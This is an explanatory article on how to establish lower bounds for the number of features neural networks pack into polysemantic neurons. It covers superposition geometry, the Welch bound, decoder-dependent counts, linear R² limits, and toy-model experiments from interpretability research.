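# Lower bounds on how many concepts neural networks pack into polysemantic neurons

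## What a polysemantic neuron is and what a lower bound must show

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to two or more unrelated properties of the input, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. These neurons occur in image classifiers and language models, and they are one reason many researchers think networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. How many more is an open question. There are mathematical upper bounds on the number, some of them enormous. It is harder to establish a lower bound, meaning a minimum number of concepts that a real, trained network must be packing into its polysemantic neurons.

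AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* discusses lower bounds in a footnote. It states that a good lower bound is hard to give in general because the estimates depend on the training data and the network's initial weights. Another version of the article adds the number of concepts to that list. One version is about a bound on how many concepts the neurons hold, and the other is about a bound on how much computation they can do. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating these two quantities as the same.

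### Neurons and features

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the activation vector. In a layer of width m, the list has m entries, each the output of one neuron, usually after a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Geometrically, a neuron is one coordinate axis of an m-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for layers in which something about the architecture, typically that nonlinearity, makes the axes special. The vectors by which a language model represents words have no special axes, because one could rotate that whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights and end up with an identical model.

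A feature, or "concept" in everyday language, is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "is written in French". Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define satisfactorily. Their working definition was, roughly, a property that a sufficiently large network would have a separate neuron for. This is reasonable, but it refers to a network nobody has built, so we can't use it to list the features of the network we are studying.

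The usual picture of how a layer represents features is linear. Feature i has a direction wᵢ, a list of m numbers, and when the feature takes the value fᵢ it adds fᵢ times that direction to the activation vector h:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here n is the number of features. A neuron responds to every feature whose direction has a nonzero entry for that neuron. The idea that real networks represent features linearly, as directions, is a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence, and most attempts to count features assume it.

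### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. To find out whether these have something in common, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to make one neuron fire harder, so that the image comes to show what excites it. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not responding to some subtle shared feature. AISafety.info gives sleekness as an example of such a feature. If the neuron tracked sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but according to the article it responds only to cats and cars.

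Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to analyze. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight governs 25 possible connections between meanings, so researchers can't study each connection separately.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In* and by then a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, looked again at the same grid of images and gave up the old reading of the neuron, deciding that it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that it fires for V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These are the further examples one looks for in the sleekness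 test, so they strongly support the new reading.

Cammarata claims more broadly that most apparent polysemanticity is of this kind. A neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones, as with a language-model neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes the line that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job and about 7% have two related ones.

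Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, as IBTimes UK reports. Earlier work gives Nanda some support. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorted the activations of language-model neurons into clusters of meaning, and the resulting explanations matched the neurons' activity better than explanations written in a single pass. This does not establish that the clusters are unrelated, because a list of cats, cars and foxes might also predict a V-shape neuron better than one vague summary would. The disagreement affects any count of features, since this neuron carries three on the old reading and one on the new.

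### Many meanings per neuron, nothing packed

A layer can have neurons with several unrelated meanings without holding more features than neurons. Polysemanticity is observed in individual neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis that would explain it. Under this hypothesis, the network represents features along overlapping directions from which their values can still be read. The case of interest has more features than dimensions.

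Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate the two ideas with a rotation. If two neurons each respond to a different feature and both feature directions are turned by 45 degrees, the first neuron's output before any nonlinearity becomes (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, but there are still only two features in two dimensions, and their directions are still at right angles. Adding the outputs and dividing by √2 gives back f₁ exactly, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives back f₂.

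The same thing can happen at any width. A suitable rotation of 100 features on 100 neurons makes every neuron respond to all 100. Counting meanings neuron by neuron would then give 10,000, although the layer still holds only 100 features.

Ordinary arithmetic can also make neurons look polysemantic. A small network that multiplies x by y can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons working on x + y and others on x − y. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find neurons that fire for either one, even though the problem has only two dimensions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that features can also come to share a neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for all of them.

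If a network has more features than neurons, and every feature affects at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to more than one feature. But however many such neurons we find, their count alone doesn't give a lower bound on the number of features.

### Two features in one dimension

Real packing can be seen in the smallest possible layer, one of width m = 1, which Shi and colleagues work out in full. There are two features. Each is present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0), independently of the other. The first pushes the layer's only activation up and the second pushes it down:

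h = f₁ − f₂

So h is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is present, and 0 when both or neither are present.

A decoder is a procedure that reads feature values from an activation vector. A simple decoder for this layer estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the decoder outputs 0 for both. No decoder can distinguish that input from one with neither feature, because both inputs give the same h. An error like this, in which other active features with overlapping directions distort the reading of a feature, is called interference. In this layer, it occurs with probability p².

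The standard score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect reading scores 1, and a decoder that always answers with the average scores 0. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the ReLU decoder scores

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

on both features. If each is present on one input in a hundred, that comes to about 0.99. At one input in ten it is about 0.89, and at one in two it is zero.

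A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which gives R² = 1/2 no matter how rare the features are. Half of the variation in h comes from the other feature, and a linear rule cannot discard it, whereas the ReLU cuts off the negative values. A researcher who tested this layer only with a linear decoder might well conclude that it represents neither feature properly.

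Training might arrive at such an arrangement because sharing the dimension gives a lower expected squared error than reserving it for one feature whenever p is below one half. Sharing gives an error of 2p², or p² for each feature, while giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always reporting the second as absent gives an error of p.

Counting readable features requires a tolerance ε. A feature counts as readable if the decoder's R² for it is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the ReLU decoder can read both features as long as each is present on fewer than about 4.8% of inputs. The packing degree is the number of features that one decoder of a stated class can read to the stated tolerance, divided by the width. Shi and colleagues, who introduced the measure, count only features that overlap with another counted one; without that restriction, a layer with one readable feature on each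 neuron has packing degree 1. For rare features, the packing degree of this layer is 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one. Raising p to 0.1 lowers it to 0 for the ReLU decoder too, even with the same weights.

### Four counts that are easy to confuse

"How many features does the layer hold?" can mean at least four things.

A layer's capacity can mean how many features it could represent, which is the number of directions that fit into m dimensions with little overlap. This number depends only on geometry and grows exponentially with m. Capacity can also mean how many features one decoder can read together when several are active on the same input. That number is generally much smaller and depends heavily on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that the width a linear decoder needs grows nearly with the square of k, the largest number of features active at once. Sparse optimisation,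 which searches for the few active features that would explain the activation vector, needs a width only roughly proportional to k.

A layer can store more features, if they are computed elsewhere, than it can compute itself. Adler and Shavit, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, quantify this gap for certain families of true-or-false tasks. A width of order log n is enough to store n answers, but a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m answers.

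The last quantity is how many features a particular trained network actually uses. The question about real networks concerns this number, which the other three don't determine. A layer with room for a million features may use only fifty if its training rewarded only fifty.

The phrase "lower bound" can mislead, because in theoretical work it often refers to the number of neurons. Such a theorem shows that any network that handles n features in a certain way needs at least some number of neurons. It therefore sets an upper limit on how many features a network with m neurons can handle in that way. Adler and Shavit's result limits features like this, so it would still hold for a network that computes only three. Theorists also publish constructions, which are explicit weights with which m neurons handle n features. A construction guarantees a minimum number of features, but only for those weights,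 which training may never find.

### What a lower bound for a real network requires

A lower bound on packing would be a claim that a trained network holds at least N features. One list of N features that stands up to scrutiny is enough to support it, even if the list is incomplete. If N is larger than the layer's width, the layer is packed.

The features on the list have to be distinct, and the cat-and-car neuron shows how easy it is to list features that aren't. Dividing features too finely can also make the list too long. "French text" and "French text about cooking" might be two features, or the second might only be a combination of the first with another feature, so anyone who counts both has to justify it.

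The statement must also name a decoder and limit what that decoder can compute. If the activation vector contains enough information to reconstruct the whole input, an unrestricted decoder can calculate any property of the input, including properties the network doesn't use. The list of features would then be endless, and it would describe the decoder more than the network. The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt also requires a single decoder that succeeds on every listed feature, with the errors averaged over the same inputs. A hundred separate tests, each on its own hand-picked data, do not establish that. The statement must specify those inputs along with the tolerance, because the one-dimensional layer can pass or fail at the same ε depending on how often its features occur.

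The remaining requirement is evidence that the network uses each feature, and a good decoder provides little of it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The second level is that a decoder can read the feature accurately, and the fifth is that the network's behaviour depends on it. To support a fifth-level claim, a researcher must intervene by removing or strengthening the feature in the activations and check that the output changes through the expected pathway. A decoder can accurately read a feature that fails this test. A later layer may also use a feature without recovering its value to the chosen tolerance, so requiring both kinds of evidence will exclude some features that the network uses. These omissions only make N smaller, so the lower bound still holds, but wrongly including a single feature can make it false.

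## How many feature directions fit in a layer

One way to estimate how many features a layer holds is to count the directions that fit in it. An m-dimensional space has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but many more fit if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. This is the basis for the claim that a network could represent exponentially more features than it has neurons.

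The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Perpendicular directions have an overlap of 0, and identical ones have an overlap of 1.

### The exponential count

A short proof in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, builds the directions by flipping coins. Each of the m entries of a direction is +1/√m or −1/√m at random, so every direction has length 1. The overlap between two of them is then the average of m random signs, and its typical size is 1/√m. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average can stray from zero, gives the probability that a pair exceeds an overlap tolerance ε:

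P(|overlap| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−mε²/2)

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n directions. The chance that at least one pair exceeds the tolerance is no more than the sum of the pairs' individual chances, which is less than n² exp(−mε²/2). If n is at most exp(mε²/4), this bound is at most 1, so the chance is below 1 and some outcome of the coin flips keeps every pair within the tolerance. A set of about exp(mε²/4) such directions therefore exists.

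For Llama 2 7B, a language model with a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at an overlap tolerance of 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at 0.2. Such sets are easy to find. If we draw 2,800 directions at random, there is at least a 99% chance that every pair overlaps by at most 0.1.

The formula gives a much weaker bound at small tolerances. At a tolerance of 0.05 it guarantees only 12 directions, even though the coordinate axes alone provide 4,096 perpendicular ones. The bound exceeds 4,096 only above a tolerance of about 0.09, which is nearly six times the typical overlap of 1/64.

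Many papers, including *Math for AI safety* (2026), derive the same exponential growth from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma states that n points can be mapped into a space whose dimension grows only with log n while the distances between them stay nearly the same. If the points are perpendicular unit vectors, their images are nearly perpendicular. Finding the largest possible number of directions is a harder problem, which mathematicians study as spherical codes. Luisto's *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reviews it for a few specific large dimensions. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that the number is at most about exp(C·mε²·log(1/ε)) for some constant C, so the coin-flip exponent is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

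### The Welch bound

We can also ask how much overlap is unavoidable. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n > m, the Welch bound is

largest overlap ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

The proof starts with an n-by-n matrix of all the overlaps, with ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because all the directions lie in m dimensions. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least n²/m, and their sum equals the sum of the squared entries. The diagonal contributes n, so the squares of the other n(n − 1) entries add up to at least n(n − m)/m. Their average square is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that.

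At m = 4,096, a million directions must include a pair with an overlap of at least about 0.016. For twice as many directions as dimensions, the figure is 0.011, and it never exceeds 1/64, even for a trillion directions. So the bound does not limit n once the overlap tolerance is a little above 0.016. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that a set of directions reaches the bound only when it is an equiangular tight frame, a balanced arrangement in which every pair has the same absolute overlap. One example is three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, where each pair has an absolute overlap of one half.

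### Fitting directions is not reading features

The same three directions show that a layer can have room for every feature's direction and still fail to distinguish different inputs. The directions add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same activation vector as an input with none. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by giving red, green and blue one direction each. A dark red, with one third red and no green or blue, then has the same activation vector as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours can be active at once, each activation vector corresponds to only one combination of colours.

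Interference can also make a reading wrong when no two inputs coincide. Suppose we read feature i by taking the inner product of the activation vector with wᵢ. The result is fᵢ plus an error, which is the sum of every other active feature's value times its overlap with wᵢ. With k active features, values of at most 1 and overlaps below 0.1, the error is below k/10. For k = 5 that is below one half, so a threshold at one half separates present features from absent ones. For k = 20 the error could approach 2, which is larger than the signal. Keeping it below one half would require an overlap tolerance of 0.025, at which the coin-flip formula guarantees only one direction for m = 4,096.

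Feature directions don't strictly need small overlaps, however, because the direction used to read a feature can differ from the one used to represent it. Garg and colleagues give an example with features for "cat" and "happy":

- The feature directions are (1/2, √3/2) for cat and (1, 0) for happy, which overlap by one half.
- The reading directions are (0, 2/√3) for cat and (1, −1/√3) for happy.

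Interference depends on the overlap between the direction used to read one feature and the directions of the other features. If two features each have a reading direction perpendicular to the other feature's direction, both readings are exact. A linear decoder can also read very large sets of features constructed so that their directions are all nearly parallel.

### The width that reading requires

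Garg and colleagues then ask how wide a layer must be for a single linear decoder to read all n features. The error in every feature has to stay below a tolerance ε on every input with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. For a fixed error tolerance below one half, and n large enough compared with k, they prove two results:

- A width of order k²·log n is enough.
- A width of order (k²/log k)·log(n/k) is necessary.

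The first result follows from the coin-flip construction. Errors from k features can add up, so each overlap has to be below ε/k, and the formula becomes n = exp(mε²/(4k²)). At m = 4,096 and an error tolerance of one half, this guarantees 28,000 features if five are active at once, but only 12 if ten are. The second result shows that, for any choice of feature and reading directions, the required m grows almost as fast as the square of k.

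Sparse optimisation does much better. One version, basis pursuit, finds the feature values that would produce the observed activation vector and have the smallest sum of absolute values. Classical results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order k·log(n/k) is enough for basis pursuit to recover the values exactly if the feature directions are suitable, as random directions usually are.

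The table compares the three expressions for a million features. The theorems leave out constant factors, so the numbers show how the required width grows and are not actual widths.

| Decoder and type of result | Expression | 10 active | 20 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation, sufficient | k·ln(n/k) | 115 | 216 |
| One linear decoder, necessary | (k²/ln k)·ln(n/k) | 500 | 1,440 |
| One linear decoder, sufficient | k²·ln n | 1,380 | 5,530 |

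The linear case matters because a neuron in the next layer can't run an optimisation: it has only a weighted sum and a nonlinearity to work with. Garg and colleagues show that the nonlinearity doesn't remove the near-quadratic cost: for features that are either present or absent, the necessary width has the same form even if the decoder adds a constant and applies a ReLU. (The next layer can take only as many such readings as it has neurons.)

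These guarantees all cover the worst combination of active features, and typical combinations are easier. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse a ReLU decoder that must identify which features are active. For suitable arrangements and randomly chosen active features, it succeeds with high probability for up to order m/log n active features. If it must succeed on every combination, the limit falls to around √m. In one of their arrangements, with 50 features in 25 dimensions, the worst-case theorem covers at most three active features, but the decoder correctly identifies all six in one example they show. A network that tolerates occasional errors might therefore use far more features than the worst-case theorems permit.

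### Why a linear decoder needs so much width

The proof of the necessary width starts from another n-by-n table. The entry in row i and column j is the response of feature i's reading direction to feature j. Accurate reading requires the diagonal entries to be close to 1. The table has rank at most m because all n features pass through m activations.

By Alon's 2003 theorem, a table of this kind must have large rank if its diagonal entries are 1 and all others are small. So if m is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k, which means that one feature interferes noticeably with the reading of another.

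A single interfering pair is not enough to break the decoder, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of about n/(4k + 1) features and find an interfering pair in each. The features form a graph, with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Because every group of that size contains a line, Turán's theorem, a standard result about graphs, implies that the graph has many lines. Some feature's reading direction must therefore respond too strongly to at least 2k others.

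At least k of those 2k responses have the same sign. If those k features are on at full strength and the feature being read is off, each of the k contributes more than ε/k to the error. The total error is then more than ε, so the decoder fails on an input it was supposed to handle.

### Linear R² scores add up to at most the width

If features are uncorrelated, the R² scores of linear decoders fitted to a real layer add up to at most m across all features. We therefore can't demonstrate packing by counting the decoders with a high R², despite the result that k²·log n suffices.

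To see why, we can rescale each feature to have variance 1. The layer's m activations can supply at most m uncorrelated signals of variance 1, and any linear decoder is a weighted sum of these signals plus a constant. The best possible R² for a feature is the sum of its squared correlations with the signals. Each signal's squared correlations with the n features add up to at most 1, since the features can't explain more than all of its variance. The best possible R² values for all n features therefore add up to at most m. Shi and colleagues give an equivalent result for linear representations, that the total squared error of a linear decoder is at least n − m.

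The layer of width 1 with two opposed features reaches this limit exactly, because each feature has a linear R² of 1/2. If we require an R² of at least 0.95, a layer of 4,096 neurons can have at most 4,311 readable features. We therefore can't use linear R² to show that a layer holds many more uncorrelated features than it has dimensions, even if it does.

The number of correlated features can exceed the limit, but this is not evidence of packing. If a layer represents 4,096 features perfectly, a million different weighted sums of those features will each have a linear R² of 1, even though the layer holds only 4,096 independent quantities.

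Garg and colleagues measure success differently, which is why their finding that a linear decoder can read exponentially many features seems to contradict this one. Suppose there are 28,000 present-or-absent features at m = 4,096, with five chosen at random to be active on each input and all overlaps below 0.1. Each reading is always off by less than one half, and typically by around 0.035. But each feature is present on only about one input in 5,600, so its variance is tiny, and even these small errors, once squared, are large by comparison. The plain inner-product reading therefore has an R² of about −5.8, which is worse than always answering with the average. The best linear decoder, which shrinks its answers towards the average, has an R² of about 0.15.

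Both results are correct for this layer. Thresholding the same readings at one half gives an R² of 1 on all 28,000 features and a packing degree of about 6.8. Using R² to demonstrate packing of sparse, uncorrelated features therefore requires a decoder with a nonlinear step.

### How trained directions compare with random ones

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured the geometry of 40 weight matrices from published models and tools. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, wide auxiliary networks that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units at a time. The other 16 came from inside a language model. Each matrix contains more directions than dimensions.

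They computed the average squared interference under the best linear reading of each set and divided it by the theoretical minimum, the square of the Welch bound. Random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, and all 40 trained sets scored higher, from 1.0055 to 1.2018, so a ratio of 1 is not a sign that training has found an efficient arrangement.

The R² sum explains this. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear R² scores add up to exactly m if the directions span the layer, and the average interference is smallest when every feature has an equal share, m/n. The shares are almost equal for random directions and less equal for trained ones. For one small model, sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy scored between 1.0038 and 1.0065, lower than those for the trained model in all ten layers tested. This is good evidence that the unevenness comes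 from what the model learned and not from fitting an autoencoder, although it rests on one pair of models.

A ratio near 1 also doesn't show that a decoder can recover the features. Borobia and colleagues point out that several copies of the same set of perpendicular axes give a ratio of exactly 1, although no decoder can distinguish a feature from its duplicate.

### Estimating the tolerance from token embeddings

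The exponential formula requires an overlap tolerance, ε, but a trained network has no predefined value for it. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tried to infer ε from token embeddings, the vectors that first represent the words and word fragments in a language model's vocabulary. Guha computed the cosine similarity (overlap after rescaling to length 1) of all pairs of embeddings in a model and set ε to two standard deviations above the mean similarity. This cutoff is a heuristic meant to separate accidental overlaps from meaningful ones, such as those between "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

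In 14 of the 45 models, ε was above 0.2 and embeddings often pointed in broadly similar directions. Most of these models were narrower and used the same matrix for input and output tokens. In the other 31, ε was below 0.1 and most overlaps were close to zero. Guha estimated capacities only for these 31 models.

For Llama 2 7B, ε was 0.0645. A standard form of the random-vector formula then allows about eight directions, and a version fitted to simulated random vectors allows 277, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concluded that training packs directions far better than chance. To model this, he used gradient descent to push up to 32,000 vectors apart in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions, and fitted a new formula to the largest overlap that remained:

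n ≤ m·exp(mε²/C), with C ≈ 1.293

A version with more fitted parameters gives a capacity of about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. Its estimates for most other models in the class range from about half a million to 100 billion.

The comparison with chance is flawed because it mixes two kinds of tolerance. The packing formulas limit the largest overlap between any pair, whereas Guha's cutoff leaves some pairs above it by design. If we applied his method to 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, ε would be about 0.03, less than half of Llama's value. Random directions would therefore pass the test that supposedly requires optimised packing. They would also reproduce his finding that ε tends to be smaller in wider models, since their typical overlap in m dimensions is 1/√m.

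The capacity estimates also depend heavily on the choice of formula and ε. The one-parameter formula gives about 2.2 billion directions for Llama 2 7B, over 50 times the figure from the longer version, although both fit the simulated overlaps closely. At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by almost a million. The simulations stopped at 32,000 vectors, so every published capacity is a large extrapolation. Guha considers the absolute values unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

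The estimate also assumes that features in later layers tolerate the same overlap as token embeddings. Guha presents this as a hypothesis and proposes testing it by measuring overlaps in intermediate layers. Even if the test supported the hypothesis, the estimate would only give the number of directions that could fit in a layer. At a given tolerance, that number is the same after training as before it, when the layer has learned no features.

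## Small networks with known features: how training data sets the count

In a small network trained on synthetic data, we can count how many of the available directions training fills, because the experimenter chose the features.

### The toy autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues built the standard example. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input is a list f of n feature values. Each feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is random between 0 and 1, and is otherwise 0. Sparse features are those with a low p. A weight matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ, turns the input into m activations, h = Wf. The output layer reuses the same matrix:

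output = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The reading of feature i is therefore the inner product of wᵢ and h, plus an adjustable constant bᵢ (the bias), followed by the ReLU. Training minimises the average over inputs of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − outputᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ is a number the experimenter chooses to set the cost of errors on feature i.

After training, a feature's weight vector has a length near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't, so we can count the represented features from the weights. In one experiment there were 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before. When all the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. A version without the ReLU never represented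 more than five.

As in the layer with two opposed features, sparsity favours sharing because two features are rarely active together when p is small. A negative bias also helps, because it can remove small positive overlaps that the ReLU alone would let through.

### Dedicated, shared or dropped

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the first's, and p from 1 down to 0.01. The phase diagram has sharp boundaries between regions where the second feature is dropped, shares the dimension, or occupies it alone. They also calculated the loss of three candidate solutions, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and found similar boundaries.

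The calculation is short if we leave out the bias. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. The average of f² is p/3, so dropping the second feature costs I·p/3. If the features share the dimension in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active, and each output is then off by the smaller of the two values. This costs (1 + I)p²/6. For I up to 1, sharing is cheaper than dropping the second feature when

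p < 2I/(1 + I)

If the features are equally important, sharing is better for any p below 1. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when each feature is active on fewer than about 18% of inputs.

Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath that revealed another regime at high p in the network without a bias. When both features are important, their weights can both end up near 1/√2, pointing the same way. The layer then stores only the sum of the features and outputs half of it for each. With equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss for opposite directions once p exceeds 4/7. The R² is one half for both features, so at any reasonable tolerance the count falls from two to zero.

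Elhage and colleagues also trained a larger network, with 30 dimensions, on data with 400 equally important features. Over a wide range of sparsity, it represented about 60 features, arranged in opposite pairs, and dropped the other 340. Sparser data raised the number represented. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled it, but adding features to the data made no difference if they already far outnumbered the dimensions. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions and still leave out most of those available.

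The hidden dimensions of this autoencoder aren't strictly neurons, because nothing makes its axes special. Elhage and colleagues therefore tried a version with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU in the hidden layer. With dense features, each neuron responded to one feature. With sparser features, polysemantic neurons appeared, sometimes alongside single-feature ones in the same network. Because these networks were hard to optimise, the researchers trained 1,000 for each setting and showed the best. The result of a single run also depends on its random seed. The setup is somewhat artificial because copying an input doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and if the hidden layer has a bias, it learns values that keep the neurons in the range where they behave linearly.

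### Feature capacity

When features share dimensions, we can ask what fraction of a dimension each one gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call this fraction the feature's capacity and define it as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. Overlap with other features makes the denominator larger, so the capacity is smaller. A dropped feature has capacity 0.

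The capacities of all n features sum to at most m. To see why, suppose the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance between fᵢ and the reading wᵢ·h is ‖wᵢ‖², and the variance of the reading is Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)². So Cᵢ is the squared correlation between fᵢ and its reading, which can't exceed the R² of the best linear decoder for fᵢ. Across all features, these R² values sum to at most m, so the capacities do too. Capacity depends only on the weights, so the limit holds whatever data the network was trained on.

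The pentagon is a good example. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, training spreads the directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If we give them length 1, each direction overlaps its two neighbours by 0.309 and the two farther ones by −0.809. The denominator is

1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5

so each capacity is 1/2.5 = 2/5, and the five add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

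The ReLU removes the negative overlaps but not the positive ones. Lengthening every direction to 1.203 and setting the bias to −0.447 would make the readings exact when a single feature is on at full strength, but a feature at half strength would read as 0.28. The trained networks have a slight negative bias, which removes some of the interference and shrinks the readings less.

Elhage and colleagues then made one of the five features sparser than the rest. Its neighbours moved closer to it, and beyond a certain point the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the fifth feature. Changing how often one feature occurred had reduced the count from five to four. The total capacity was 2 in both arrangements, so the number of features can't be inferred from it.

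Counting the features with nonzero capacity can also mislead. A hundred directions spread evenly around a circle have a capacity of 1/50 each, which again adds up to 2. But neighbouring directions overlap by 0.998, so the toy decoder's output for an active feature's neighbours would be almost as large as its output for the feature itself.

### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues found an exact condition for sharing in a different toy network, which computes a number from its features instead of storing them. Its neurons square their inputs, and its target is Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the feature's importance. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

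L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, which for these features is the average of fᵢ⁴. It is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The first sum penalises giving a feature the wrong weight. The second penalises overlaps, which add unwanted products of two features to the output. The higher the kurtosis, the more dropping a feature increases the loss relative to overlap.

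With six features of importance 1 and three neurons, we can give three features a dimension each and drop the rest, for a loss of 3(κ − 1), or let all six share the three dimensions, with capacity 1/2 each. At the best direction length, sharing gives a loss of 12(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which is smaller exactly when κ is above 3.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that this threshold holds for any number of features and any importances. When kurtosis is 3 or below, sharing dimensions never beats giving each of the m most important features its own. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, while much more important features still get their own and much less important ones are dropped.

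If each feature is active with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when active, its kurtosis is 9/(5p). This is 1.8 when the features are always active, 3 at p = 0.6, and 36 at p = 0.05. The best weights for the six-feature network therefore represent three features on dense data, one per neuron, and six on sparse data, two per neuron.

The exact value of 3 applies only to this network and its loss. Scherlis and colleagues saw the same general pattern in experiments with ReLU and GELU neurons (the GELU is a smoother relative of the ReLU). But the task also matters. When they trained Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder with six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, whereas in their own network a feature that important got its own dimension.

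### Correlated features

So far the features have been independent, which is unrealistic for language, where a text that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December. Elhage and colleagues found that a network gives correlated features perpendicular directions if it has room and similar directions if it doesn't. With even less room, it merges them and stores only their combination. It tends to give opposite directions to features that rarely occur together. In an experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, sparse features formed a hexagon with the two features in each pair side by side, and each pair gradually merged as the features became denser.

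Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text. The features were 10,000 common words, each with the value 1 if the word appeared in a passage and 0 if it didn't. We can treat their threshold of 0.5 as an R² tolerance of ε = 0.5, which allows the decoder to miss up to half of each word's variance. With 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. That makes about 5.7 readable words per dimension.

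Some of this success comes from context. The word "Beatles" had an R² above 0.5 on ordinary passages but close to zero when it was the only input word. In 81% of the test passages that contained it, the other words improved the decoder's reading of it. The directions of related words overlap, so the band members' surnames raise the reading for "Beatles", and the bias and ReLU suppress most false positives when the word is absent. I hesitate to say that the layer holds "Beatles" as a separate feature, since much of what the decoder recovers is a good guess from other words, but a count based on R² over ordinary text still includes it.

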